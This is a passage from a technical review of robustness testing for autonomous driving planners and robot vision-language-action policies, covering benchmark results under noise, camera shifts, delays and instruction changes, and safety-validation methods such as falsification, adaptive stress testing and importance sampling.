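Persistent noise does more harm because its errors add up, while independent errors partly cancel. Five independent errors that each turn the wheels by one degree typically total about 2.2 degrees, but five in the same direction total 5 degrees.

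This happens even though the persistent noise is weaker at any given moment, with a typical size of σ/√(2θ), or half of σ, compared with σ for the independent noise. But over a time t of several seconds, the uncorrected error in steering angle or speed grows to roughly 0.5σ√t with persistent noise and 0.32σ√t with independent noise, assuming nuPlan's step of a tenth of a second. Some of the persistent noise's extra harm therefore comes from a total error about 1.6 times as large, however well the planner recovers.

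A planner that replans ten times a second gets about five chances to correct a disturbance that lasts half a second. CaRL seems to make these corrections, since its scores are nearly the same under both kinds of noise. In one example with persistent noise, Diffusion-Planner's car drifted from the middle of its lane for several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, which shows the compounding error described earlier. The imitation planners had large drops in score even though they had trained on some artificially disturbed positions. The results come from three random seeds, and Diffusion-Planner's scores vary by about 7.5 points at the highest noise strength, so the size of its extra drop is uncertain.

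At the highest strength, noise lowered every planner's score by fewer points in the new cities than on Val14, although Canevaro and colleagues also write that noise compounds the difficulty of new cities. Strong persistent noise lowered Diffusion-Planner's score by 37 points (41%) on Val14 but by 7.5 points (20%) in the new cities. Steering noise probably has less effect on a car that is hardly moving. CaRL's results fit the claim better at lower strengths, since medium persistent noise lowered its score by 2.7 points in the new cities and 1.5 on Val14.

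### Doubts about CaRL's lead

Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several scoring limits for the new cities. A car can stray 3 metres outside the drivable area before it counts as a violation, up from 0.3, and the minimum time to collision is 0.5 seconds, down from 1. This was reasonable because under the normal limits the human's own path scored about 65 instead of 90. But the familiar and new cities are now scored under different limits, so the drops in the table probably understate the decline. The change may also favour planners that take tight gaps or leave their lane, as CaRL did to avoid a pedestrian in one example. The published comparison gives the effect of the normal limits only for the human replay, so we can't tell how much the ranking depends on the relaxed limits.

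CaRL's training may also have suited the score. *CaRL* describes a version trained on twice as many samples, with a reward that reflects the trade-offs in nuPlan's closed-loop score. Together these changes added about 2.5 points, and the Val14 results in *Shift & Drift* match that tuned version. Training towards a score can also worsen things the score hardly measures. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised another planner, Plan-R1, from 85.5 to 88.9 on Val14, while its peak jerk increased. Still, a reward that resembles the score can't fully explain CaRL's lead, because PDM-Closed picks its path with a function much like the score and fell to 48.

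CaRL was the only planner in the comparison that learned by reinforcement learning, so its results are weak evidence about the method in general. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), reinforcement-learning agents trained on nuPlan succeeded less often and left the road more often on Waymo's data than agents trained on Waymo's data. Agents trained on Waymo's more varied data left the road less often on nuPlan than agents trained on nuPlan itself, which suggests that variety in training also matters. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) gives CaRL 18 out of 100 for left turns at traffic lights in the CARLA simulator, where five other planners score 100.

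The self-play planner in *TerraTransfer++* offers some independent evidence that a planner can transfer without imitating human drivers. On a different closed-loop score that runs from 0 to 1, it reached 0.71 in scenes from Waymo's data and 0.65 in those from nuScenes, but only 0.36 in those from KITTI-360, a German dataset. Poor maps may explain some of that drop, because the lanes and road edges for KITTI-360 had to be reconstructed from laser scans.

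The ranking in *Shift & Drift* also changes with the traffic. When IDM cars replace the recorded ones, PLUTO's score in the new cities rises from 36.7 to 63.0, while CaRL's falls slightly to 70.3. PLUTO then scores higher than CaRL in Berlin and San Francisco. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that IDM cars leave PLUTO more room. But in the same traffic, the score for the human driver's recorded path drops from 90.7 to 71.6, with at-fault collisions in 22% of scenarios, although the real driver hit nobody. A collision in reactive traffic can therefore be caused by the simulation rather than the planner, and CaRL's 70.3 is close to the replayed human's score.

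CaRL is probably the most robust of these five planners. Its advantage under noise is large and appears in both kinds of traffic. Its advantage in new cities is less certain, and attributing it to reinforcement learning would require results from more than one planner trained that way.

### Errors in predicting other road users

All of these tests give the planner the true positions of nearby road users, but it must still account for where they will go next. *ControlledShifts*, from August 2026, measures how much forecasts of their movements worsen in unfamiliar scenes. Navarro and colleagues divided about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's data in different ways, each time holding back one kind of scene for testing. The table gives the average change for five predictors from scenes like those they trained on to the held-back scenes.

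| Scenes held back | Error in final position | Predicted paths that hit someone |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Those with the most irrelevant road users, who are then deleted | +21% | −22% |
| The 15% most relevant to safety | +11% | +26% |
| Those with unusual road layouts | +13% | −5% |

A predicted path counts as a collision if it comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path. Of the three deliberate shifts, the shift to safety-relevant scenes increases distance error the least but is the only one that increases predicted collisions. Average distance error is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a forecast is.

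*ControlledShifts* doesn't connect the predictors to a planner, so a 26% increase in predicted collisions can't be converted into a number of crashes. A forecast error does harm only if it changes what the planner chooses, and in ordinary driving it often doesn't. PDM-Closed, for example, scores 92 on Val14 even though it assumes, often wrongly, that everyone keeps their current speed and heading.

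Forecasts matter more when the planner needs someone else to give way. Hallgarten and colleagues tested a version of IDM with a rule for changing lanes. It reached the target lane 52% of the time, more often than any other planner in their main comparison, but collided in a fifth of the lane-change scenarios. Some of the collisions happened because it expected cars approaching from behind to brake, and they didn't. A wrong forecast can also make a planner stop unnecessarily. In one *Shift & Drift* scene, all five planners had trouble predicting a bus's movements and stopped when they didn't need to or in a poor place.

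## Robot manipulation policies under small changes to the scene

Most of the driving planners tested so far received a clean list of the objects around them. A vision-language-action model (VLA) instead receives camera images, an instruction and usually the measured position of the robot's arm. Shifting the camera changes most of this input even though the task stays the same.

OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024, uses an image encoder to turn the camera picture into vectors that a language model processes alongside the words of the instruction. The language model then predicts the robot's next action much as it would predict text. Each action has seven numbers (three to move the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it), and the model picks one of 256 possible values for each. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a smaller network that produces a short sequence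 of continuous movements, called an action chunk.

LIBERO, which Bo Liu and colleagues published in 2023, is the standard simulated test. Researchers usually run 40 of its tasks, in four groups of ten. In the Spatial group, the robot picks up a black bowl from different places, and in the Object group, it puts a named grocery item in a basket. The Goal group has different tasks in the same kitchen scene, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. The Long tasks have two stages, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing it. The models train on demonstrations of the same tasks, and many now succeed more than 95% of the time.

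### Cameras, starting poses and five other changes

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made seven kinds of change to these tasks and tested ten models. Here are the success rates, in percent, for five of them:

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
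| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

The paper's headline result is that success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under "modest" changes. They fell below 30% for six of the ten models when the camera moved, and for three when the arm started in a different pose. But not all of the changes were modest. The camera could tilt by as little as 2 degrees, but it could also move to twice its normal distance or swing as much as 75 degrees around the scene.

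A camera on the robot's wrist helps a lot, partly because the test moved only the external camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external view, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. When they blacked out both views, success was almost zero.

Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where to reach. Combined changes also did more harm than their separate effects would suggest. If a new camera angle alone preserved 60% of the successes and image noise alone preserved 80%, both together would preserve 48%, assuming their effects were independent. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than such calculations predict in 2,000 trials for each pair of changes.

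More varied training data narrowed the gap, but unevenly. After training on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 67.9% to 79.5% on the full benchmark. With a moved camera, its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, although the training angles differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees. With a changed starting pose, it rose from 21.7% to only 30.3%. The new data contained no changed starting poses because Fei and colleagues made it by replaying old demonstrations in altered scenes, and a recorded movement generally fails from a different starting point. Reinforcement learning didn't help either, since RIPT-VLA, which adds it to OpenVLA-OFT, scored 68.4%, against 69.6% for the original.

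### Delayed actions

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models (VLAs) with 22 disturbances, each at three strengths. The disturbances affected the scene, the images, the instruction, the readings of the arm's position and the commands sent to the motors. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of clean runs and, on average, in 40% to 63% of disturbed ones.

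The ranking changed somewhat. π0.5, the successor to π0, stayed first and UniVLA stayed last, but CogACT rose from fifth to third. CogACT trailed AVA-VLA by one point in clean runs, only two runs out of 200, but led it by almost nine points in disturbed runs.

The overall drop probably overstates how fragile these models are. Saving the camera images as JPEGs at quality 90, which a person would hardly notice, cost π0.5 22.5 points and AVA-VLA 34. None of the 22 disturbances, even at its mildest, left π0.5 above 76%. Yet π0.5 scored 93% with five extra objects on the table, after scoring 75.5% with one. Something other than the named disturbance seems to lower success in the disturbed runs, and the paper doesn't explain what. So light JPEG compression is probably a fairer baseline than the clean runs for judging the effect of delay:

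| Model | Clean | Light JPEG compression | Actions 1 step late | 3 steps late | 5 steps late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 72.5% | 63.5% | 35.0% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 64.5% | 65.0% | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 70.0% | 59.0% | 44.0% | 14.5% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 50.5% | 51.0% | 34.0% | 15.5% |

Against that baseline, a one-step delay does little harm to three of these models, but a five-step delay costs between 22 and 56 points.

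Delay matters because the robot executes ten actions before the model receives new images. Without delay, each action is based on an image between 0 and 9 steps old, or 4.5 on average. A five-step delay raises the average to 9.5.

Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from a cup and each action moves it 1 cm. The model outputs ten moves, but only five have run when the next images arrive. These show 5 cm still to go, so the model outputs five more. The gripper then makes all ten remaining moves and ends up 5 cm too far. A planner could correct for this if its input included the commands that haven't run yet. Action chunks reduced compounding error in the experiments of Simchowitz and colleagues, but they also leave the robot unable to react until the next images arrive.

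Dropped commands did less harm than late ones in every model. When the simulator replaced 20% of π0.5's actions with no movement, the model still succeeded in 72.5% of runs, probably because the next images showed how far the arm had moved.

### Instructions that do not decide the action

In *LIBERO-Plus*, rewording the instruction lowered the models' success rates by about 25 points on average, less than most other changes did. This is weak evidence that the models understood language well, because they often seemed to ignore the instruction. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks as before. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different item, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the models usually still went for the original item.

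LIBERO makes this possible because most of its scenes, except those in the Goal tasks, come with only one task, so the picture alone identifies it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with the instruction replaced by a random sentence. On the Spatial tasks, the models still succeeded in 37% to 75% of runs. On the Goal tasks, success dropped from at least 97% to between 4% and 12%. A model that can't tell ten tasks apart would get about 10% by always doing the same one. The drop on the Goal tasks is hard to reconcile with Fei and colleagues' report that a blank instruction caused a large drop only on the Long tasks, although they tested a different model.

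Jiang and colleagues also kept the scene fixed and asked for another object that the robot could see and reach. They counted which object it tried to pick up:

| Setting | Model | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
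| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The models may fail to interpret the instruction, or they may interpret it correctly without acting on it. Jiang and colleagues favour the second explanation. A simple linear classifier they trained on the internal representations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 identified the requested object almost perfectly. They also estimated that the instruction contributed less to the action than either the images or the arm's position.

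Neither result is conclusive. The classifier read the positions in the network where the instruction had entered, so the object's name would be expected to remain there. The classifier's result shows that the model retained the word, but not that it connected the word to the right object. In one example, the model's attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce. The contribution estimate is also a poor measure of the instruction's influence. The instruction's share for π0.5 was only about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, but a random sentence still cut success there by about a third. In *LIBERO-MOR*, adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5%. So the text clearly affects these models, even though it rarely decides which object they pick up. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause.

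The training data is a likely cause. Before fine-tuning on robot tasks, π0.5's representations of instructions were grouped by the requested object, but afterwards many were grouped by scene. This shift would be expected from data that nearly always pairs each scene with the same task.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tested this explanation by writing 59 new instructions for existing LIBERO scenes. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of runs on the original tasks but only 21.4% on the new ones, where π0 succeeded in 8.6%. When the instruction named a different object to pick up, π0.5 succeeded in 29.3% of runs. When the instruction named a different destination for the same object, π0.5 failed all 260 runs. The severity of the problem seems to depend on the setup. On new objects in LIBERO's Object scenes, π0.5 completed 37.7% of runs in Hou and Zhao's tests but only 11.5% in those of Jiang and colleagues.

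Hou and Zhao then trained π0.5 on some of the new tasks. Training on a single new task raised success on that task from under 4% to 90%, though memorising one more movement would be enough for that. With five new tasks and one original one, success on the new five rose from 0% to 28%. With the same five and all 40 original tasks, success on the new five reached only 4%. Hou and Zhao see this as a fundamental limit of current VLAs, but the evidence for that is weak. Both runs had the same number of training steps, so the 45-task run had far fewer steps for each new task. They also trained only a small set of added weights, on one consumer graphics card. The experiment does suggest that a few hundred extra demonstrations won't fix the problem.

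### Failure and recovery on physical robots

Real robots also have to cope with slack joints, imprecise motors and slipping objects. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested three VLAs and ACT, a smaller imitation policy, on a cheap tabletop arm. They trained the policies on 100 human-guided demonstrations of each task, recorded on the same arm, and ran 20 trials per policy on each task. They varied the objects' positions but didn't deliberately introduce faults.

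| Policy | Move a pen | Sort blocks by colour | Pack several snacks | Put a pen in a holder | Average | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95% | 10% | 55% | 65% | 56% | 8 of 26 |
| Wall-X | 95% | 0% | 30% | 80% | 51% | 8 of 39 |
| ACT | 75% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 34% | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 5% | 10% | 45% | 33% | 1 of 31 |

The last column shows how often a policy recovered after something went wrong during a trial. Even π0.5 did so less than a third of the time, and with so few cases its lead over Wall-X could be due to chance. More than 90% of failed trials included an unstable grasp, and more than 90% included a loop of movements that made no progress. Like the delivery robot that kept trying the locked door, these policies often repeated an action that had just failed. Nearly all of the trials that involved sorting by colour had grasping problems too, so the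 poor results on that task are not good evidence that the policies ignored the instruction.

*X2Real* (2026) points out that studies of real robots are usually small because each trial needs a robot and often a person to set up the scene, watch for danger and judge the result. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread this work across seven universities that already had the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator sets up a scene of their choice, writes an instruction and runs two unidentified policies from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress and says which did better.

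A ranking comes out of these preferences through a version of the Bradley-Terry model. In its basic form, the probability that policy A beats policy B is

p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

where θ is a policy's strength. A difference of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues add terms for the difficulty of the task, because a comparison reveals little when the task is trivial or impossible for both policies. They collected 612 comparisons of seven policies. To check the ranking, they also ran every policy on all the tested tasks, for 4,284 runs in total. The crowd-sourced ranking matched the full results better than a conventional evaluation at a single site did.

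RoboArena compares policies across varied real conditions, but it doesn't measure robustness because it has no nominal condition from which to calculate a drop in performance. A policy can also rank first while failing most tasks. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead standardises the robot, lighting, layout and reset procedure for 18 real tasks, alongside 42 simulated ones. This reduces variety but makes it easier to change one condition at a time.

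### How well simulated scores predict real success

Published correlations between simulated and real results are mostly high. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated success at picking up objects correlated at 0.96 with results from 752 real RoboArena tasks. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the hand-built simulator with a neural network that generates the video a robot's cameras would record. Its scores for eight policies correlated at 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard, and the evaluation took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks.

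Agreement was weaker in cluttered scenes. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 across five policies, using 295 real trials, although the policies ranked in the same order. With only five policies, the conventional 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.3 to 0.98, so the result is weak evidence either way.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores match. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated trials but 50%, 40% and 30% of real ones, their simulated and real scores have a correlation of 1. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, but scores were slightly higher in its simulator than on the real robot. It recommends using the simulator to choose promising policies, which only requires ranking them correctly. Tuning a policy to raise its simulated score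 is riskier. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to reproduce those gains on a real robot.

None of these comparisons used LIBERO, so they don't show that a policy that scores well on *LIBERO-Plus* or *LIBERO-MOR* will tolerate a moved camera or a late command on a real robot. The best evidence that a LIBERO weakness carries over is the test with changed instructions, where π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 went for the wrong object almost as often on real robots as in simulation.

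## Searching for the situations in which a planner fails

Fixed benchmarks run a set list of scenarios, which may not include the situations a planner handles worst. Simulating ordinary traffic at random until the planner fails can find these situations, but a good planner fails so rarely that this takes a very long time.

Suppose a planner crashes in a fraction p of simulated drives. In n independent drives we expect np crashes, give or take about √(np), so the relative standard error of the estimated crash rate is

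√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

An error of 10% requires np = 100, or about 100 observed crashes. If the crash rate p is one in a million drives, that takes 100 million drives. At 15 seconds each, the length of a nuPlan scenario, this is 48 years of driving, or 17 days on 1,000 simulators running at real-time speed. Getting within 10% with 90% confidence takes about 270 million drives. A short test proves little, because a planner with this crash rate has a 37% chance of completing a million drives without a crash. Developers also have to repeat the test when they change the software.

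*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three aims that a validation method might have: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures happen. Most of these methods treat the planner as a black box, meaning they control its inputs and observe its behaviour without using its internal workings, so they work on neural-network planners as well as rule-based ones.

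### Falsification

Falsification looks for any input that makes the system break a formal requirement. Take the requirement that a car must always stay more than 2 metres from a pedestrian. If d(t) is the distance between them at time t, the margin for a whole drive is

margin = min over t of d(t) − 2

A drive whose closest approach is 5 metres has a margin of 3, and one that comes within 1.5 metres has a margin of −0.5, so it breaks the requirement. The search then works like this:

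1. Engineers choose what may vary, such as when the pedestrian starts walking and how fast, and set a range for each.
2. The simulator runs one combination and returns the margin.
3. An optimiser uses the margins so far to choose the next combination.
4. The search stops when it finds a negative margin or runs out of time.

The optimiser uses the margin to find changes that bring the planner closer to failure. If the closest approach falls from 5 metres to 2.4 when the pedestrian walks slightly faster, the optimiser can try a faster pace still. A pass-or-fail test would record two passes and wouldn't show that the second was closer to a collision. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists genetic algorithms, tree search and reinforcement learning among the optimisers that researchers have used.

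A failure found by falsification may be very unlikely. For example, an oncoming car can nearly always cause a collision by swerving across the road at the last moment, whatever the planner does. Falsification also tends to converge on one failure and leave the others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

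### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the likeliest failure instead. They train a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the disturbances, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements, at each step of a simulation. A probability model says how likely each disturbance x is in state s, and the agent receives

- log p(x | s) at each ordinary step
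- a fixed bonus if the simulation ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d is how far it was from a failure

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so more likely sequences earn a higher total reward. If the bonus is large enough, the agent does best by finding the most likely sequence that ends in failure. When disturbances are normally distributed, three consecutive disturbances of one standard deviation are about 20 times as likely as one of three standard deviations with none on the other two steps. The agent would therefore prefer to make a pedestrian drift off course rather than lurch suddenly, if both end in a collision.

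Lee and colleagues used the method to test prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The prototypes were compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the agent chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator and could replay any failure from its list of seeds. The researchers also built a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only the new one fails, and used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. A car company could use this version to check whether a software update has made anything worse.

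Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The agent controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. The car used a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that stopped for the nearest pedestrian in the road but ignored anyone still on the kerb. Two search algorithms, tree search and deep reinforcement learning, found collisions that arose from this gap. Deep reinforcement learning found more likely collisions and needed fewer simulation steps.

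Koren and colleagues knew about the gap and say that their driving model isn't safe. The experiment therefore shows that the search can find a known weakness, which is less impressive than finding an unknown one. They also replaced log p in the reward with −log(1 + M), where M is the distance of a disturbance from its expected value, scaled by its usual spread. This substitute penalises the single disturbance of three standard deviations less than the three small ones (1.39 against 2.08), although the single disturbance is far less likely under their own model of pedestrians. As a result, the reward was not always highest for the most probable collision.

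Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that falsification, even when it accounts for likelihood, tends in practice to find collisions the car couldn't have avoided and to find the same types repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a wider range of failures.

### Adversarial traffic

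A tester can also train the surrounding drivers to cause a crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues did this on a simulated three-lane highway in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). Every tenth of a second, a neural network chose an action for each of the eight nearest cars, either a lane change to the left or right or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. The 33 possible actions per car allow more than a trillion combinations at each step. The network received a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise.

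Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train a network to cause crashes, because almost all of the training data came from moments when no crash was near. Feng and colleagues therefore estimated the risk of a crash in the next second or so and trained the network only on moments when there was some risk. This removed 99.3% of the steps from the training data, and the network learned to cause crashes. In one crash, the test car dodged a vehicle that cut in and hit another in the next lane. In another, three cars worked together to box it in. The first crash is useful to a developer, since a planner should check the next lane before it swerves. The second has little relevance to real traffic, because drivers rarely work together to cause a crash.

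Generative models can keep adversarial traffic closer to real behaviour. A model trained on recorded driving can produce many continuations of the same scene, and a tester can select the ones that bring the planner closest to a crash, or steer the model towards them. Peng and colleagues already use such a model for the traffic in nuPlan-R, but they use it to score planners rather than to search for failures. However, such a model is unlikely to produce situations that its recordings lack, such as a crash site.

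### Importance sampling

None of these searches gives a crash rate, because they make danger more common than it really is. Importance sampling corrects for that. Let P(x) be the probability of a drive x in ordinary traffic, q(x) its probability in the more dangerous test traffic, and A(x) a function that is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. With n drives sampled from q, the estimate is

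crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ A(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Each crash counts for less in proportion to how much the test exaggerated its likelihood.

Suppose a sharp cut-in happens in one drive in 10,000 and causes a crash 1% of the time, and crashes have no other cause. The true crash rate is then one in a million drives. If the tester makes cut-ins happen in half of all drives, each drive with a cut-in is weighted by its real frequency divided by its test frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 drives there will be about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Without the added cut-ins, the tester would need about 100 million drives to reach the same precision.

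The estimate is unbiased only if q gives some probability to every drive that could end in a crash. If pedestrians caused as many crashes as cut-ins but the test traffic had no pedestrians, the estimate would still be one in a million when the true rate was two in a million, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. If the test traffic included pedestrians but made them too rare, the estimate would usually be too low and would occasionally jump when a pedestrian crash occurred and was given a very large weight.

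Feng and colleagues trained their test traffic to make this estimate as precise as possible. Most cars drive normally, but selected cars make a dangerous move at selected moments with a learned probability. The table shows how many tests were needed to reach a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
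| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The first row has the best support. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic and about 3 million in the trained traffic, and the reweighted crash rate from the trained traffic matched the rate from the ordinary traffic. About one drive in 310 in the trained traffic ended in a crash, and the reweighting counted each of these, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. At the rate they report, though, the ordinary drives would have included only about 37 crashes, too few to reliably detect a difference of a fifth or more between the two rates.

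The physical tests used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two closed tracks in Michigan. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which tracked the car's position and fed the simulated traffic into the car's software. This setup tested the planner's decisions with real steering, brakes and delays, but it probably tested the sensors very little, because there were no other vehicles on the track for them to detect.

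The headline speed-up of 100,000 comes from these track tests and is much less certain than the speed-ups from simulation. The figure of 25 million drives must be a calculation, since nobody drove the car that many times, and there was no independent crash rate to check the result against. The speed-ups also leave out the work of training the traffic. Even a perfect estimate would only give the crash rate in the simulator's version of ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues varied moving vehicles and the shape of the road but left other factors, such as weather, to later work.

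### Invalid inputs

Those methods assume that the planner receives sensible data, whereas a program called ASTAA tests what happens when it doesn't. Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (2018), describe five years of using ASTAA on 17 systems, including humanoid robots, an uncrewed boat and the motion planner of an autonomous helicopter.

The components of a robot usually send each other messages, such as the current speed or a list of obstacles. ASTAA intercepts some of these while the robot or its simulation is running, and replaces a single field with one of a list of values that tend to cause errors, such as infinity, a huge number or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). It lets other messages through unchanged, so the robot starts up and operates normally in between. Meanwhile, it checks for crashes, frozen programs and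 violations of safety rules such as a speed limit.

One robot was programmed to slow down if its speed was above a limit. Any comparison with NaN ("not a number") is false, so when the speed reading was NaN, the robot kept accelerating. It would have slowed down on the same reading if it had been programmed to slow down unless its speed was within the limit. Another vehicle broke its limit only in reverse, because its speed was then negative and so always below the limit.

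Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects. A single bad value, sent once, could trigger 42% of them. Simple checks on incoming data would have prevented all but 14 of the bugs they could classify. About 69% crashed or froze the program, but that share is high partly because some systems had no written safety rules to check. In one system that had such rules, 64% of the bugs broke a rule without a crash or freeze.

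These were mostly prototypes, and Hutchison and colleagues didn't compare ASTAA with other test methods, so we can't infer from the results how common such bugs are in commercial cars. The results do show that a planner can fail for reasons unrelated to traffic, such as the NaN bug, which a search that varies only the behaviour of other road users would miss.

### Avoidable failures

If a pedestrian steps out 3 metres in front of a car moving at 10 m/s, the car will hit them, because even at 7 m/s² it needs about 7 metres to stop. Counting that as a fault in the planner is a mistake unless the planner could have done something earlier. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy* (2022), build this into their definition of a bug. If V^π(s) is how well policy π does from state s, and V*(s) is the best that any policy could do from there, then s is a bug when

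|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0

One study tested neural policies on symbolic planning problems in which the policy had to reach a goal. The search began at a state in the original problem and took random walks of up to five steps at a time, favoring states where the policy did badly. It then ran the policy from the states it reached. The table gives averages per problem.

| Domain | States tested | Policy failed | Failures that were avoidable | Failures that a short search proved avoidable |
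|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 145 | 116 | 100% | 65% |
| Transport | 151 | 100 | 100% | 98% |
| VisitAll | 79 | 76 | 100% | 20% |
| Floortile | 186 | 185 | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Spanner | 143 | 140 | 0% | 0% |

In the first three domains, every action can be undone, so the goal is always reachable and every failure is due to a fault in the policy. In Spanner, the policy failed from 140 of 143 states, but none of these failures was due to a fault in the policy because no plan existed from any of the 140. A test that only counted failures would have ranked the Spanner policy among the worst.

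Deciding whether a failure was avoidable is as hard as planning, and engineers often train a policy because planning is too slow. The short search in the last column tries every sequence of up to two actions, handing control back to the policy after each one. If the policy reaches the goal after any of them, the original failure was avoidable; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* instead compares the policy's results on two related states. For example, if a delivery truck completes its route with half a tank of fuel but fails with a full one, the second failure can be identified as a bug without a search.

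More recent work applies this beyond symbolic problems. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) runs a search-based planner on each task the system fails. If the search finds a solution, the fault lies with the system. If it doesn't, the task may be impossible, or the solution may be longer than the search allows. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) narrows the definition of failure in another way. It counts only catastrophic failures, so a robot that finishes late still passes.

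A fair comparison has to give both planners the same information, because a planner that knows a pedestrian will step out can slow down in time, and the planner under test did not know this. The result also depends on when the test starts. If it had started two seconds before PDM-Closed's collisions with jaywalkers, some of them would have appeared unavoidable, even though a planner that looked further ahead might have stopped.

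Guided searches usually find more failures than random tests, though complicated guidance may not be worth the effort. *MDPFuzz* (2021) repeatedly alters starting situations and favours those that lead to low reward or unfamiliar behaviour. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025), both MDPFuzz and a simpler version without the measure of unfamiliarity beat random testing on every task except a simulated moon landing. The simpler version found 33% more faults than the full one in the CARLA driving simulator and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task.

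### Simulator faults and missing situations

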